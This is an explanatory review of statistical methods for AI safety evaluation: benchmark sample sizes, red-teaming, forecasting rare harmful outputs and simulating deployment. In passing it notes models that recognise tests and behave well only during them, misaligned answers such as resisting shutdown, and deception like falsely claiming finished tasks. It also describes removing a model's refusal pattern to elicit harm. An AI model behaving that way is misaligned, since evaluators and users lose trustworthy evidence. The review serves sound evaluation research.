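| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

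The last column comes from solving the formula for n. If τ is the likelihood ratio that the evaluator wants and r is p_s divided by p_u, then approximately

n = −ln τ / [p_u (1 − r)].

A failure ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts. The choice of r, the lower rate used for comparison, matters less. Comparing a rate of 1 in 1,000 with zero instead of 1 in 2,000 would reduce the number of prompts needed from 4,602 to 2,302.

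The size of the shift an evaluator should demand depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one. This regulator should approve a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure if the failure rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

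Kaur then uses the formula to calculate that, with at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model would fail less than about once in 72,000 prompts. Kaur calls certification below this rate impossible for any benchmark of feasible size, and argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other evidence.

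Comparing two models is harder than checking one. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A buyer who sees no significant difference between two models on AdvBench has therefore learned little about whether one fails twice as often as the other.

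#### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Now suppose the model fails on exactly one of the 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio becomes

(1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n−1).

With r at one half, this is 1.54 for failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and 1.95 for rates ten times lower. It approaches two as failures become rarer, because the unsafe model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. A clean result provides less and less evidence as failures become rarer. One failure and a clean result shift the odds equally far when the unsafe model fails at a rate of 1.33 in 1,000, or about one in 750. Below that rate, one failure shifts them further.

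When the unsafe model's failure rate is above about one in 750, Kaur describes the clean result as the stronger evidence, which is correct but easy to misread. At a rate of one in 100, a single failure also favours the acceptable model, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15, because an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times. A single failure favours the acceptable model whenever the unsafe model's rate is above about one in 375. Only between about one in 750 and one in 375 is the clean result the stronger evidence while a single failure favours the unsafe model.

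A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the harmful behavior, such as giving working instructions for an attack. Passing 520 prompts provides almost no evidence that a model is incapable of it, since a capable model that rarely gives such instructions would probably pass too.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Fixed lists of prompts are only one way of testing a model. Developers also hire experts to attack it, a practice known as red teaming, and often report how frequently the attacks succeed. Kaur shows that this number alone doesn't reveal how much we learn when an attack fails. We need two rates: q₁, the chance that the procedure produces the harmful behaviour in an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. When n independent attempts all fail, the likelihood ratio is

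[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

If a red team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. Suppose a second team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones. Its failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five of them lower the odds less than one by the first team. Both teams would report the same 90% success rate against unsafe models. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real red team.

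AdvBench has the opposite problem when testers paste in its instructions unchanged. Its creators noted that most models with safety training refuse these instructions when asked directly. If a model that complies under a cleverer attack also refuses the plain instructions, then q₁ and q₀ are both close to zero, and a result with no failures barely changes the odds.

To estimate q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. If they can bring out the behaviour in only 2 of 20 campaigns against the reference, they should expect to find nothing in a new model whether or not it has the behaviour. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. According to Kaur,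 AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the behaviour in them.

A positive control doesn't estimate q₀, which requires trying the procedure on models that are in fact acceptable. It can also overstate q₁ for the model under test. If the model under test recognises tests and behaves well during them, while the reference model doesn't, the procedure will catch the reference model much more reliably.

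The number of attempts is also easy to inflate. If an expert sends 100 messages, adjusting each to the previous reply, those messages make up one attempt. Counting them as 100 independent attempts would make the result look far stronger than it is. A second independent attempt has to start from scratch, with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

### Related prompts count for less

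The same problem affects benchmarks, because many of their prompts are variations on one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench prompts were nearly identical to at least one other, using a similarity cutoff of 0.95 out of 1. At a looser cutoff of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

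A model that refuses one request for help with insider trading will probably refuse the same request in slightly different words. In an extreme case, the 520 prompts would form 52 families of ten similar prompts, and a model would pass or fail each family as a whole. The test would then contain only 52 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%.

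Results within real families are less uniform. Survey statisticians use the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size is about 153. These bounds are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

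Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the problem in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* by grouping prompts with similar meanings. They ran four sets of attack prompts on two small language models and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent observations by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. AdvBench was not among the four, but if the same range applied to it, its 520 prompts would count as 93 to 400 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be between 0.75% and 3.2%. HarmBench, another popular safety benchmark, also showed clustering, though less than most of the attack sets.

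A model may fail on one of two similarly worded prompts and not the other, so the similarity figures are only an indirect guide to ρ. But testers can't estimate ρ directly from a clean result, because all the outcomes are the same and there is no variation to compare within and between families. They have to estimate it from models that did fail, or assume a value. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes a related difficulty for benchmarks whose items come from few sources. If each category has just one source, no method can estimate from that sample how much results vary between sources. Ignoring the correlation produces false confidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating error bars for clustered questions, and only the one that modelled the clusters was accurate across sample sizes.

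Repeated answers to the same prompt cause similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. The report states that the model did worse than a fixed refusal in four cases, but those cases are prompts, not individual responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad. We can therefore use the data to estimate the share of prompts that can cause trouble, which is between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the share of responses that are bad, which is closer to what users experience.

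### From benchmark prompts to real use

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on AdvBench would apply only to prompts like those in AdvBench. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, measuring similarity by shared words and, with a neural network, by meaning. On a scale where identical prompts score one, the average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, it was 0.057 and 0.055, about a third as high.

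Some gap was inevitable, because prompts on a few harmful themes will resemble one another more than they resemble questions about homework and recipes. On Kaur's distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so the figures don't isolate a difference between tests and real use. Kaur concludes only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble what real attackers type, which is their purpose, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

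A benchmark result with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that links the test to real use. A model that refused every harmful request in English but answered every one in Welsh would pass any number of English prompts. Its failure rate in use would depend on the share of harmful requests that arrived in Welsh, and could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

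One possible assumption is that no kind of request is more than, for example, ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use would then be at most ten times the rate on test prompts, so the bound rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. The Welsh example violates this assumption because Welsh requests occur in use but not in the test. Developers can make such assumptions more plausible by drawing test prompts from real conversations.

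### How well Kaur's argument holds up

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The mathematics is elementary and, as Kaur acknowledges, goes back at least to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand on how to interpret zero events. It is easy to check, and the main figures follow from the formulas, but the choice of numbers to put into them is weaker.

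Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them for each benchmark, and used the same rates for tests that measure different things. One of the eight tests, for example, measures how often a model refuses safe prompts. The conclusion that a benchmark of 520 prompts is adequate at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and inadequate at 1 in 10,000 would still hold under other reasonable assumptions. But we don't know which of these rates applies to a given model and type of harm.

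A harm that is rare in use can be easy to find in a test. Suppose only one conversation in a million asks for help building a biological weapon, and the model helps half the time. A harmful answer then occurs once in two million conversations, far below Kaur's boundary. Yet a tester who sent ten independent requests for such help would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The impossibility result applies to failures that remain rare even when testers try to elicit them. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular type of weapon falls into this category, since nobody has measured the rates well.

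The result also assumes a limit of 100,000 prompts. Ten million independent prompts would move the boundary to about one in seven million, although writing that many unrelated prompts might be very hard. The result covers only passive tests that count failures on independent prompts. It doesn't rule out a search that adapts to the model's replies, which Kaur leaves as an open question, or extrapolation from signs that the model came close to failing.

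#### Testing the steps of a rare event

Some rare outcomes require several steps, which testers can examine separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that place an AI agent at successive stages of a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, and record whether it can complete the next stage.

Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If its true chance of success were 8.8% at every stage, it would fail all 40 attempts only 2.5% of the time. Its chance of passing all four stages in a row would be 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident from the 40 failures that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt.

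If the agent instead keeps its progress after each failure, the same test supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. So what a test with no failures proves depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails in real use, which the test doesn't measure.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption", and note that the test doesn't check it. It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. If one user in ten knows a trick that makes both stages of a two-stage task succeed, and everyone else fails, then each stage tested on a random user succeeds 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 1% of users will finish the task, but 10% will. The method can support much stronger conclusions from a small test than the rule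 of three can, but only by relying on stronger assumptions about how the agent will behave in use.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Some feared harms have never been recorded, so nobody can compare test scores with outcomes. One example is a chatbot enabling people without training to make dangerous viruses. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory protocols, but this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot can do the lab work. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure *uplift*, meaning how much more people can do with a model than with existing tools such as search engines. They found that earlier studies by AI companies often had too few participants or no proper control group.

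*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block some dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

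Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 participants with models reached it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Participants with models also tended to get further through the procedures. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers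 estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Like a clean benchmark result, "no significant difference" can mean that a study was too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose in advance the smallest uplift that would be worrying, such as fivefold, and then test whether the data rule it out. The interval for the primary endpoint runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the trial provides fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift for these novices, tasks and models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

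The trial also simplified the problem, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory and did the steps as separate tasks instead of a single project. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate because newer models and more experienced users could do better.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using trials like this to find out whether benchmark scores predict uplift. Researchers would run trials on several models and fit an equation that predicts each model's uplift from its scores. They could then estimate a new model's uplift without a full trial. The 2025 trial can't provide a clean data point for this equation because participants could switch between models with different scores.

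## Forecasting rare model outputs from a small set of test prompts

A benchmark result with no failures gives only a loose upper bound on the failure rate, partly because it records each answer as a pass or a fail. A model that refused two prompts may still be more likely to comply with one than the other. If testers sent each prompt 10,000 times, the model might comply once with the first and 50 times with the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

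Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that an answer to it shows a particular bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. Testers can measure this rise over a few hundred prompts and extrapolate it to many thousands.

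### How the forecast works

Testers first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p. They can sample many answers and count the bad ones. If the bad output is one fixed sentence, they can instead multiply the model's probabilities for its successive words. This takes much less computation and works even when p is too small to observe by sampling.

They then convert p into an *elicitation score*:

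ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Any value of ψ converts back to a probability between zero and one, whereas a straight line through the probabilities or their logarithms would eventually give a forecast above 100%.

The next step is an assumption about the tail. According to extreme-value theory, if the highest value in a growing sample settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. Writing S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ, this means that for high scores

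ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They motivate the choice by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

Testers fit this line to the ten highest scores by least squares. To forecast the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b here, which doesn't follow from its previous line.)

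Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts and finds that it is at least 0.01% for one in 100 of them and at least 0.1% for one in 1,000. The line through these two points has slope a ≈ −8.0 and intercept b ≈ −22.4.

| Share of prompts at or above this level | −ln p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
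| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts lowers −ln p by 25%, so a tester who saw nothing worse than 0.1% should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about 2% of the time. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast would be 5.9%. A fit to ten points depends less on any one of them, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between evaluation sets still matter.

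The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The same line also gives the *behaviour frequency*, the share of prompts above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output if users send each of the n prompts once. It can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. For 50,000 prompts that each produce a bad output one time in 10,000, it is 99.3%.

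### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They divided these into separate evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For two Claude models and their base models, they forecast the worst-query risk in each deployment set and compared the forecast with the measured value.

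They also tested whether models answering multiple-choice questions would choose "misaligned" options, such as resisting a shutdown. The 100,000 prompts in this test were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the elicitation scores and extended that curve instead. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of one means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

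| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better than the bell curve in every row, probably because the bell curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which may carry little information about extreme ones. The line also underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

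An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In most of these misses, both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

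The errors for misaligned answers are much smaller, but they include questions on which some evaluation prompt had already made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned answer. On the other questions, where a forecast is most useful, the average absolute error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve method. When the researchers averaged the model's answers over several questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

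Most of the tests on dangerous information measured the probability of one prewritten sentence, or of a keyword within it. This misses correct answers that are worded differently. It can also count answers that would not help anyone do harm. For example, one of the 19 questions asks which strain of anthrax a Japanese cult used, which is a historical question. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in the evaluation set would remain the worst.

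The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which at least one deployment prompt succeeded more than half the time but no evaluation prompt did. This is a hit rate, and as with Finley's tornado forecasts, we can't judge the forecast's accuracy without the false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't give.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Finding rare harmful answers by repeated sampling takes many samples. If a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration.

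To alter the model, they partly remove a pattern in its internal activity that is associated with refusing. For each sampled answer x, they compute its probability under the original model, p(x), and under the altered one, q(x). A judging program sets h(x) to one if the answer is harmful and to zero if it isn't. With k samples, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

(1/k) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] h(x).

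Suppose the altered model gives 250 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each of them is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The same experiments show that testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate how many requests a model might answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. With fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had looked safer than Qwen.

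The importance-sampling estimates are less certain for very rare outputs. Angell and colleagues checked them against 10,000 plain samples per prompt and excluded prompts whose samples contained no harmful answer. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000, yet one published estimate is five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

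ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* earlier studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the rare output is a single word or part of one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator, whose results could be inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates how often prompts from a fixed source lead to extremely long or repetitive answers.

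#### The test on 7,725 paraphrases

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways. The rewrites kept the meaning and used no tricks, but they often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewrite that had the highest estimate.

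The researchers then randomly split the 7,725 rewrites, using 30% as an evaluation set and 70% as a deployment set. They wanted to predict the chance that at least one of n deployment prompts has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below the threshold, this chance is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts are above the threshold τ, the predicted chance that at least one of 100 new prompts is above it is 63%. The predictions matched the results on the deployment set well at several thresholds.

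This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because Angell and colleagues did not extrapolate the tail. They took F directly from the evaluation set, so the formula would give a probability of zero for any threshold that no evaluation prompt exceeded, however many prompts followed. They also seem to have split the rewrites without grouping them by request. If so, the chance that all 25 rewrites of a given request landed in the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500, and almost every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request in the evaluation set. Holding out whole requests would have been a stricter test.

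### When the highest scores leave the line

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) contains the closest thing to an independent test of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method to forecast how likely models were to start a reply with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The forecast of the worst-query risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250, was about 60 times too low, though Schwarzer and Niekum chose that example to illustrate a large error.

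They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of prompt that are riskiest in deployment. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, they made 0.32% of the prompts much stronger attacks than the rest. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the weaker attacks gives no information about how well the stronger ones work. The prompts in Jones and colleagues' main test may have been unusually uniform, since one model wrote them all from one set of instructions, which could explain why their forecasts were less often too low.

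The other assumption is that the tail stays straight. Extreme-value theory describes departures from a straight line with a *tail index* ξ, which is zero for the Gumbel family, positive for heavier tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 was 2.1%. If the tail had the same slope at the one-in-1,000 point, the figure would be 14% with ξ = 0.3 and 0.6% with ξ = −0.3.

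Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases. The standard error of the tail index ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k for k extreme scores, or about 0.32 when k is ten and ξ is zero. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that small samples can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, and so 100 extreme toxicity scores per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect a problem with the smaller sample.

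Zhou's results also give the Gumbel assumption some support. On a scale that stretches out probabilities near zero and one, the tail indices of four models were between −0.18 and zero. But Zhou measured the toxicity of one answer per prompt, so these results are only indirect evidence about elicitation probabilities.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error on many sets of training prompts, then test it on new ones. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. However, a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When the researchers trained without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11%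 to over 50%.

### From more test prompts to real use

In the tests by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues, the deployment prompts came from the same source as the evaluation prompts. The results are evidence that scores on a small sample can help predict rare outputs in a larger sample of the same kind. They don't show that the scores predict a model's behaviour with real users, whose requests may differ from the test prompts and may change over time. Schwarzer and Niekum found that such differences can make forecasts less accurate. When they drew the evaluation set from only the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment set from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

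Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study what happens when future queries differ from past ones. For many kinds of risk, they hope the two will be similar, so developers could build evaluation sets from previous usage or from a small trial release. They concede that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. They also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and refitting the line as new queries arrive. They didn't test refitting, but it should help if queries change gradually. It would help less with a new kind of attack that works the first time someone tries it.

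The scale of real use also makes forecasting difficult. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes extrapolating from a few thousand queries to millions, but the forecasts of worst-query risk stopped at 90,000. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and their tests covered at most three. A larger deployment is also more likely to include kinds of prompts that the evaluation set lacks.

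Even with an accurate forecast of a model's outputs, a developer could not estimate the number of harmful incidents without also knowing how often people send the relevant kind of prompt and how often a bad answer leads to an injury. Traffic researchers, who use extreme-value methods to estimate crash rates from near misses, can compare their forecasts with recorded crashes. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues had a comparable record of harm.

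## Predicting how often GPT-5 models misbehave before their release

Jones et al. and Angell et al. could check their forecasts only against more test prompts. A company that runs a chatbot can check its forecasts better by grading the model's later replies to users. Williams, Sheahan et al. (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast each model's *misbehaviour rate*, the share of its replies that a fixed grading procedure marks as undesired, and then measured the same rate in conversations with real users.

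### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Some weeks ago a user asked GPT-5.2 for a cover letter, received a draft, and then asked it to look up the company's address. The researchers keep the conversation up to that last request, delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything before each message and delete everything after it.
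2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how many replies the grader marks. The resulting share is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

If the grader marks 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Yu and colleagues had to multiply a benchmark's failure rates by estimates of how common each type of request is. Those estimates are unnecessary here because a random sample includes each type of request roughly in proportion to how common it is.

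### The design of the study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. GPT-5 came first and served only as a starting point. For each of the other three releases, the researchers forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

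They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The *previous-rate baseline* assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did. The other method uses what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, real conversations picked because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI publishes the results in the safety reports that accompany its models, and it cautions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. To turn them into forecasts of real rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of content,

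log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β,

to the three earlier models. Two unknowns and three data points make for a shaky line. Difficult prompts existed for only nine of the 20 kinds.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts, publicly filing them with the hypotheses and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, although the system card is dated 5 March. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after the release. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The researchers therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the blinding because the data are private.

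### Whether misbehaviour rose or fell

The simplest forecast for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The two methods can be compared in 27 cases, nine kinds of content for each of three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
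| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

To express an accuracy in bits, assume that rises and falls are equally common and that the forecast is equally accurate for both. The direction then has an entropy of one bit, and a forecast that is right with probability a supplies

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

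This gives about 0.60 bits for 92% accuracy and 0.005 bits for 54%. The first assumption is roughly true here, since eight of the 13 rates rose and five fell. But with only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to 99.8%, or 0.06 to 0.98 bits, and the interval for the difficult prompts runs from 25% to 81%. These intervals are too narrow if the cases are related, which they may be because they come from only three releases and one change in training could move several rates at once.

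Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties, where the test predicted no change. All three came from the extremism prompts, which no model had failed, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. In the ten cases where the difficult prompts predicted a rise or fall, they were right seven times and the simulation was right nine times. Counting ties as errors is fair, because a test that every model passes can't predict a direction. But part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one set of prompts that had become too easy.

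A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, the simulation's 74% accuracy corresponds to 0.17 bits under the same assumptions, and the other method's 59% corresponds to 0.025 bits. Exactly one method was right in eight of these cases, and in six of those it was the simulation. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time.

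### How close the forecast rates were

Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because any method that gets the large differences between types of misbehavior roughly right will have a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

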